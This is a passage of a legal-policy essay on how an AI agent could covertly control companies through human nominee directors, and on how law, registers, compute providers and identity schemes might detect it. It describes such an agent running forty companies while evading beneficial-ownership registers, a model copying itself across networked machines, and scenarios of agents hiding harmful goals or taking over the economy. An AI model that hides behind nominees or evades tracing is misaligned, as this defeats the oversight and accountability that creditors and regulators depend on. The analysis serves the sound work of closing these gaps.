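### Fictitious payers and foreign owners

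The clause in India's benami law on untraceable or fictitious payers seems well suited to an AI controller, because officials can use it without finding a payer. For example, Ms Reed might hold a flat in Mumbai that the agent arranged to buy.

If Mr Hale paid, this is an ordinary benami transaction, and it shouldn't matter that he left the choice of flat to software. Officials would need the clause only if they couldn't find him.

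If the agent had no operator, much would depend on how it paid. If it used an invented human name, such as Mr Voss's, the payer on record would plainly be fictitious. If it paid from a cryptocurrency account in nobody's name, officials could say that the payer was untraceable. Ms Reed might object that the clause still refers to a "person" and that no person paid. That defence seems poor, because a fictitious person by definition doesn't exist, and she would in effect be admitting that she can't say where the money came from.

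The clause would probably not apply if Alder had paid for the flat out of its trading income, because the payer would then be a real company that anyone can look up. An agent that runs a business can easily buy things this way, so the clause is most useful at the start, when the money has to come from outside the business. Even when the clause applies, officials can take only the flat. Ms Reed is the only person who could be imprisoned, and only if she had the unlawful purpose that the offence requires.

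The laws in the Philippines, Thailand and Saudi Arabia would be less useful because they mainly punish citizens who front for foreigners. If Mr Hale is a foreigner and the business is closed to him, they apply to him much as they would have applied to Mr Voss. An AI agent has no nationality, and a court would be unlikely to stretch a criminal statute to treat it as a foreigner. A citizen who fronted for an agent with no operator might therefore commit no offence.

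### Sanctions and the Tornado Cash ruling

The United States has already tried to put a piece of software, Tornado Cash, on a sanctions list. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 100 units of the currency Ether, into a shared pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw the same amount to a different address, so the public record doesn't connect the deposit to the withdrawal. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a network of many computers, process the deposits and withdrawals without human help.

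The developers could originally change these programs. In 2020, they permanently gave up that power over at least twenty of the contracts in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. North Korean hackers were among the users, and in August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, including its website and 37 smart contracts. Six users sued. One of them had used the service to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

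They won on appeal in November 2024. Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the law lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The court concluded that the permanent contracts were not property under that law (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). Property must be something that can be owned, and nobody could own these programs, change them or stop others from using them. Willett accepted that OFAC's concerns about money laundering were legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the law, which dates from the 1970s.

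The decision was about whether software can be a listed person's property, so it doesn't settle whether software can itself be a listed person. Tornado Cash also had an organisation of token holders who could vote on some of its features. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Sanctioning Authority Over Decentralized Cryptocurrency Trading Software*, the court declined to decide whether that organisation was an "entity" that OFAC could sanction. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the court's reasoning would not seem to apply where such an organisation still has some control over its software.

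On 21 March 2025 OFAC took Tornado Cash off the list. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* quotes the official reason, a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" raised by applying sanctions to new technology. The government then told the trial court in the US Treasury's *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot.

One of the developers, the Russian Roman Semenov, stayed on the list after the software came off it. OFAC removed one of its two grounds for listing him and kept the one relating to North Korea (OFAC, 2025). Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that neither the ruling nor the delisting directly affected the criminal cases against the founders.

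Alder's agent differs from the Tornado Cash contracts in ways that help the authorities. It runs on computers that belong to somebody, and it stops if nobody pays for them. If Mr Hale can change its instructions or switch it off, the court's reasoning doesn't protect the agent. Money in an account that only the agent can open can also be owned, since whoever has the password can keep everyone else out.

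Suppose the UK has listed Mr Hale. If he directs the agent, the UK's control test plainly covers Alder. If he doesn't know what the agent does but can still give it new orders, the test probably covers Alder too, because it depends on whether he could get his way "if he chose to". A working login gives him existing power, much as holding an undated resignation letter would. If he has lost the login, he has no more influence over Alder than a stranger has.

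The American 50 percent rule depends on ownership, so it would cover Alder only if Mr Hale owned at least half of it. The failed trust helps the authorities because shares that he paid for are probably his, regardless of the deed.

If the agent has no operator, there is nobody whose listing could extend to Alder. UK ministers can designate individuals, companies, organisations and loose groups, but an agent with nobody behind it is none of these. Under American law, it would also be unclear whose foreign interest the government was blocking. A government could more simply list Alder, which is a legal person, or Ms Reed, but the agent could then have someone else form a new company, as Mr Voss could have done.

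### Should the law change its definitions?

The most direct reform would be to make AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, which would make them responsible for the damage they cause. Brensing argues that blaming the operator works only while the operator has some real control. Without that control, the operator's responsibility is a formality, and the law needs another way to hold someone or something to account. Brensing quotes two American scholars, Hadfield and Koh, who accept that an AI agent could be sued in its own name only if it had assets in that name for a court to seize.

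Brensing's own plan is more cautious than full personhood. An AI system would run an operating company with a limited purpose, and a holding company under human control would own that company and bear ultimate liability. If the operating company ran out of money, its creditors would at least know to claim against the holding company. A pilot with EU limited companies is in preparation.

Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none should do so for now. His main objection is that people would "hide behind synthetic fronts". If a driverless car were a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which would be pointless if the car owned nothing. Engineers would gain protection similar to shareholders' limited liability by building systems that act independently and then disclaiming control of them. Petrin shares this worry.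 He also doubts that personhood would make it easier to reach assets that an AI system controls, because courts already seem able to reach them.

The Alder example supports them. If the agent were a person, it could be Alder's shadow director, which would close the gap in section 251. But Mr Hale could then argue, as Mr Holland did about his corporate director, that the decisions were the agent's and not his. The liquidator would have exchanged a doubtful claim against Mr Hale, who has money, for a good claim against the agent, which has only what he left it.

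Giving AI controllers legal personhood to make them answerable would also make hidden control more secure, because the agent could enforce its arrangement with Ms Reed. The trust of her shares would have a beneficiary, her promise to obey would bind her, and the agent could sue her if she stole the money.

The law could also treat the system as its operator's legal agent and attribute its acts to the operator, as it attributes an employee's acts to an employer. At present, only humans and legal entities can be legal agents. Petrin prefers agency to personhood for AI systems, though he thinks existing law is adequate for most cases and sees no sign of courts moving in this direction. Deciding when the software had gone beyond the tasks it was given would be hard.

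This second approach looks better for hidden control of companies. Parliament could leave the word "person" unchanged and provide that directions from an AI system count as directions from whoever operates it. That would cover an operator who starts an agent and then doesn't supervise it, which is the case where the present law is most uncertain and where someone with money is most likely to escape liability. It would not cover an agent with no operator, but personhood would not help much there either, unless the agent owned something that the creditors could not already reach through Alder.

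### The tests compared

The table assumes that Mr Hale is human and that Ms Reed is Alder's only director and registered shareholder. Every entry is an inference from existing law.

| Test | Mr Hale directs the agent | Mr Hale set it going and doesn't know what it does | No operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow director | Mr Hale | Uncertain; more likely Mr Hale if his aim was specific or he received reports | Nobody |
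| Director's duties | Ms Reed is liable; so is Mr Hale if he dishonestly assisted her breach | Ms Reed is liable; dishonesty is hard to prove against Mr Hale | Ms Reed alone is liable |
| Trust of the shares for the agent | Fails; the shares are Mr Hale's if he paid for them | Fails; the shares are Mr Hale's if he paid for them | Fails; the shares belong to Ms Reed, or to whoever paid for them or their heirs |
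| UK register | Names Mr Hale | Names Mr Hale if he paid for the shares or has a right to direct Alder; otherwise probably Ms Reed | Probably names Ms Reed |
| Indian benami law | Ordinary rule applies if Mr Hale paid for the property | Ordinary rule applies if Mr Hale paid for the property | Clause on fictitious or untraceable payers may apply, unless Alder paid |
| UK sanctions | Alder's assets are frozen if Mr Hale is listed | Frozen if Mr Hale is listed and can still instruct the agent | Frozen only if the government lists Alder itself |
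| US 50 percent rule | Alder is blocked if Mr Hale is listed and owns half of it | Alder is blocked if Mr Hale is listed and owns half of it | Does not apply through the agent; the government would have to list Alder itself |

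## Finding an AI controller: evidence, blind spots and proposed remedies

A court can apply the right test to Mr Hale only after somebody has found him. An investigator first has to learn that software sends Ms Reed her instructions, then trace the software to whoever runs it. Nobody appears to have done this yet for a company with a hidden AI controller, so the best guide is the evidence investigators have used to expose human controllers.

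### Evidence against a controller with no body

Suppose Alder fails and its liquidator starts by interviewing Ms Reed. She can tell him that she signed whatever arrived by email, and for how long she did so. That shows she gave up her own judgment, whoever wrote the emails. She is less able to help him identify the sender. A nominee who has met her controller can describe his face or recall a remark about where he lives, but Ms Reed has only an email address and the name Mr Voss, which may be invented.

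The messages are probably better evidence against an AI than against a human, who can give orders by telephone. An agent that runs a company by email creates a dated instruction for every lease and payment. It usually keeps notes too, because without them it would forget its decisions, as Luna forgot its staff handbook at the San Francisco boutique.

Ms Reed's bank also knows which account her pay comes from, and Alder's bank can see who logs in to release payments and where the profits go. If the profits go to Mr Hale, an investigator can trace them to him even if he never wrote an email.

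Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025) bases a proposed reform on this. It predicts that people who set up AI-run companies will still want the money, so it would count anyone who benefits from a company as a beneficial owner. Colombia's definition already includes the right to receive dividends. Registers might then have to collect details of companies' assets, bank accounts and payments. At Alder, the change would help most if Mr Hale started the agent but doesn't know what it does, because he would count as an owner if he took the profits. Lawmakers would have to draft the definition carefully, since Ms Reed's fee is also a benefit. If the agent has no operator, tracing the money may identify nobody, because the profits could stay in Alder or pay for stock and computing.

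Other kinds of evidence disappear when the controller is an AI agent. Hidden owners tend to use what they own, like the oligarch with the private jet in OFAC's example, but an agent has no personal use for such property. Suleiman Kerimov passed on his wishes through a nephew, and Kejia Wang travelled abroad to meet accomplices. An agent has no relatives and doesn't travel, so it wouldn't leave evidence of either kind.

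The police can't arrest an AI agent, so they lose a source of evidence as well as someone to punish, because a human in custody may confess or identify the others involved. Officers who seize the computer the agent runs on could read its notes and question it, but they would have to check its answers, as Evan Ratliff did with the agents at his start-up.

### Bills, logs and similar letters

An agent has to run on a computer, and somebody usually pays for that. Mr Hale might rent a server from a cloud provider, or pay an AI company each time the agent uses its model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that providers already keep billing records and other data that cover the main things a regulator would want to monitor. But each provider sees only its own customers, and none sees what people run on their own machines.

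These records would be useful to the liquidator because they can connect companies that have nothing else in common. If one customer's account sends instructions to Alder and 39 other companies, the provider has a record of the link, even though no bank or nominee does.

Activity logs may be less precise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording every step an agent takes and giving each running copy its own lasting identifier, so that investigators can tell identical agents apart. But according to *AI Identity* (2026), only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys, which work like a common password for programs. When agents share a key, the log shows that something with the key sent Ms Reed an instruction, but not which agent.

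Agents built on the same model may also write alike. A bank that received near-identical letters from forty unrelated customers might suspect a connection, but thousands of honest businesses use the same few models to write letters, so the resemblance could be innocent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly points out that agents from one release share the same model and version, so these technical features can narrow the search to a group but cannot identify a single agent.

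A mistake that appeared in all forty companies' letters would be more suspicious but not conclusive, because agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, as the two in Anthropic's shop did. The best evidence of this kind would be correspondence from another company that included a detail only Alder had, such as the terms of an unsigned lease.

### Forty companies with forty verified directors

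Suppose one AI agent runs forty UK companies, including Alder. Each company has its own nominee, who is its sole director and only registered shareholder and has passed the Companies House identity check. The companies have different addresses and lines of business. The nominees don't know one another, or that their instructions come from software. Each believes he or she works for a businessman who prefers email. All forty companies file their papers on time.

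| Search of the public register | Result |
|---|---|
| By name | "Reed" returns Alder and no other company. "Hale" returns nothing. "Voss" returns nothing unless a nominee has reported him. |
| By owner | Either forty different people, each with 100 per cent of one company, or statements that a company has a controller it can't identify. |
| By network | Forty separate companies with no director, shareholder or address in common. |

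Every entry might be accurate. The directors' personal codes reveal no links either, because each nominee holds only one appointment.

The search by owner depends on what the nominees report. Knobel, in *Beneficial ownership definitions*, a brief for the Tax Justice Network, says that most definitions are based on shares or votes. The UK definition also covers other kinds of influence, but Companies House learns of them only if someone reports them. Careful nominees would file the statement about an unidentified controller. An analyst could then list all forty companies, but the list would also include every other company that had filed the same statement.

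Network searches work well against someone like Philip Croshaw of Sark, whose name appeared in the records of thousands of companies. Here the public records contain no such links, so the analyst would need private records and a reason to ask for them.

Alder's failure would provide one. Ms Reed hands over her emails, and the email provider's login records lead to a data centre, whereas a human controller's login records might have led to his home. The cloud provider that runs the data centre identifies its customer. If the customer is Mr Hale, the investigator has found the operator. If the provider's records also show messages to the other 39 nominees, the investigator has found the whole group through one insolvency.

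Each step requires a court order or a firm's co-operation, possibly in another country, and any of the firms may have deleted its records. The customer might also be one of the forty companies, which could happen if the agent pays for its own computing. The investigator would then be back with a nominee, who could truthfully say she had never heard of the account.

### Which human, and which AI?

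*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, divides the problem of identifying AI systems into two. It opens with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies. Three months later the FBI calls, because one of the copies or agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

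Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for finding the human behind an AI system's act, and compare it to the rules that make banks connect payments to real customers. Thick identity means telling the AI agents themselves apart by sorting them into lasting units that each pursue a consistent set of goals. In the forty-company case, the thin question is whether Mr Hale is behind the email that told Ms Reed to sign a lease, and the thick question is whether one agent runs all forty companies or forty copies run one each.

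Even after finding Mr Hale, the investigator has reason to ask which agent acted. Arbel and colleagues argue that the human may be dead, abroad or penniless. Even a careful, solvent owner can't watch every decision, since people use agents to avoid making those decisions. When a shop worker attacks a customer, the law punishes the worker as well as, or instead of, the employer, and they want it to be able to act against an AI agent in the same way.

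A penalty has to fall on the right agent to have any effect. In one thought experiment, there are twins, Anna and Betty, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. Now suppose a court confiscates everything Alder owns. If one agent runs all forty companies for a single purpose, it has lost only one of them, but if each company is run by a copy that cares only about that company, Alder's copy has lost everything.

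It is hard to tell which of these is true, because identical copies can later receive different instructions, and agents with different goals can behave alike for a long time.

### A company with a certificate

Arbel and colleagues propose to answer both questions with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. The owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale would take effect only when they recorded it publicly. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable for fraud or for leaving the A-corp short of capital.

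Each A-corp would have a digital certificate. The owner would give an AI manager a secret key, and the law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it was signed with that key or one the manager had issued. The manager could issue keys with narrower powers, such as one for purchases up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the signature against a public registry, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. An investigator could use the signatures to trace a payment back to the A-corp and its owner.

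This covers thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on the agents' need for money and computing. An agent that holds the main key can lose everything if it shares the key with an agent whose goals differ, so it should share full control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that get this wrong will run out of money. The survivors should therefore behave as single agents with consistent goals, and a fine on one would fall on the right target without anyone examining the software.

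That is a prediction about markets that don't exist yet. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models adapt to changing legal penalties. It may show that incentives can influence a model, but it doesn't show that large groups of agents would organise themselves this way.

If one A-corp had signed the instructions to all forty companies, an investigator with a single email could look up its owner. This would be a great improvement on the present register, but the listed owner might be another nominee. In support of requiring identifiable human owners, Arbel and colleagues cite the US Corporate Transparency Act, whose reporting rule no longer covers American companies. They also expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage agents from setting up many. Forty ordinary registrations would not cost much, so the deterrent effect depends on how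 much capital the law requires.

Ms Reed's case is a bigger gap. The proposal adds no new checks for people who deal on their own account, and an ordinary company with a human director would look much the same to anyone dealing with it. When she signs Alder's lease, the landlord sees a human director with a verified identity and has no reason to ask for a certificate. The email telling her to sign should carry a certificate, but she doesn't know that software wrote it.

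### Why the A-corp would have to be compulsory

Some businesses, such as lenders, would ask for certificates even without a law, because they want to know whom they can sue. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why these voluntary requests would not be enough.

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check anything.
- An agent may falsely claim to belong to an A-corp.
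- Some people want the other side to be anonymous, such as buyers of illegal goods.
- Others would rather not know, because checking costs money and they can't easily be blamed for what they didn't find out.

They would therefore require AI agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check the certificates of agents they deal with. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. The name of the agent's owner would usually stay private until investigators needed it, just as a shop can check that a bank card is valid without seeing the bank's file on the customer. A lighter version could start with fields such as finance and healthcare.

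Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms, partly because he expected them to move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues would require registration for access to American markets and computing, which an agent may need wherever its company is based.

They also respond to objections to the A-corp itself, including that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. They reply that penalties can work on any agent that tends to act in ways that achieve its goals, because taking its money makes those goals harder to achieve. This seems reasonable for an agent that is good at its job, but a fine might not have made Claudius more careful in running Anthropic's shop.

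A more serious objection is that an agent with harmful goals could behave well until it was powerful enough to pursue them, and an A-corp would help it grow rich in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues answer that without an A-corp such an agent would still seek resources, but less visibly. Courts can confiscate what an A-corp owns, and an agent that prospers lawfully has more to lose by breaking the law. Other A-corps that benefit from orderly markets would also have a reason to help stop it. But an agent that controls forty ordinary companies already has somewhere to keep its money, so the A-corp would have to offer it something better, or the law would have to make nominees harder to use.

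The remaining objection is that A-corps might gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to someone in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also bar A-corps from critical industries. This assumes that people would keep enough political power to do these things, and part of the objection is that they might not.

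### Identifiers for AI agents

Other proposals would label the agent without creating a new kind of company. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent's identifier to a user who has passed an identity check. If the forty agents had such identifiers, and Mr Hale had passed the check himself, any one of them would lead to him. But the user could be a nominee. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) addresses this risk by proposing that every agent have a human owner who is accountable in substance, "not merely form". An investigator would still have to find out whether the owner met that standard.

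*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes making registration a condition of trading for AI agents, as it already is for companies. Each agent's record would identify a responsible person and the limits of the agent's authority, and other parties' systems would reject any agent without a valid record. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on how many agents are registered. An unregistered agent could also avoid these checks if a human director handled all the company's dealings with outsiders, as Ms Reed does.

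None of this is close to general use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* considered it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on the subject, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the draft concerns agents that can access organisations' own systems. Such work should help a bank control the agents it uses itself, but it would do less to reveal who is instructing one of its customers.

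### Customer checks by computing providers

One proposal would require cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks do. The version in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would cover a customer's beneficial owners, its key staff and what it wants the computing for. In the forty-company case, this would give investigators a verified name at the point where all the instructions meet. Of these proposals, it seems the most likely to connect the forty companies without a nominee's help.

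The difficulty is scale. These proposals mostly aim at customers who use enough computing to train a powerful model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would apply the checks only above set thresholds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for measuring a customer's use: the chip's top speed, times the share of that speed in use, times the number of seconds, times the number of chips. Suppose the agent keeps one chip running all year at 40 per cent of a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second:

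10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 31.5 million × 1 ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is about 800 times as many. A check that applied only above that threshold would not cover this agent.

Checking every small customer would close that gap, but it would also mean collecting information about millions of people who rent a server to run a website. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider customer checks incompatible with privacy rules. It also doubts that providers would always notice unusual patterns of use, and emails about leases and invoices would look ordinary.

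No provider would check a person who runs a model on his own computer, or an agent that spread to other people's machines. Blycha and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four out of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result doesn't show that a model could do this on well-defended computers.

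### A duty to disclose AI instructions

Lawmakers could also require directors to declare whether they act on an AI system's instructions. Singapore already requires nominee directors to declare that they follow someone else's wishes, and Delaware's proposed AI companies would have to tell everyone they deal with that they are AI companies. If all forty nominees declared this, an analyst could find the companies in one search, and suppliers would have a warning.

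But none of the forty nominees could honestly make the declaration, because they all think they work for a person. A nominee who knew an AI system was in control might lie. Most declarations would come from directors with nothing to hide, and there could be a great many, since a director who asks an AI system for a cash-flow forecast might make one as a precaution. If half the companies on the register carried the warning, a supplier would learn little from it.

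Asking about something the director knows would work better. Ms Reed could be required to state whether she regularly follows instructions from anyone outside the board, and whether she has verified who that is. She could answer truthfully without knowing whether Mr Voss was a man or a program. The question would also cover human controllers, and would exclude directors who only take advice. A dishonest nominee would still evade it, but could no longer claim to have misunderstood what counts as AI.

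### Stricter liability for nominees

ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), by Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, proposes that every company have at least one human who is liable if nobody else can be. Knobel would suspend online company formation and have this person appear before an official when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. Countries could also require the person to live locally, or have a licensed professional confirm that they exist.

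This would stop an agent from forming a company with an invented director. In the forty-company case, however, every company already has a real human in place, and having them appear at a police station would not reveal who instructs them. The liability would matter more, because a nominee who could lose her house over Alder's debts has a good reason to find out who runs it, and some of the forty would refuse the job.

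Making nominees liable does little if they have no money or live beyond the court's reach. Liability also falls hardest on people who have been deceived, and Ms Reed can't reduce hers by identifying someone she has never met. A fairer rule would make a nominee liable for the company's debts only if she followed instructions from someone whose identity she had not checked. Ms Reed could then protect herself by insisting on meeting Mr Voss and seeing his passport before she signed anything.

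Mr Hale would escape a rule that applied only to nominees, and he might even benefit from the ordinary law of agency. Blycha and colleagues report an argument by the legal scholar Noam Kolt that an operator's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much he controls the agent, so he can reduce his liability by not supervising it. Kolt would instead divide liability among those who design, deploy and use agents, according to how well each could have prevented the harm and how much each can pay. Under that approach, Mr Hale would be liable for an agent he started and then ignored, if the investigator could find him.
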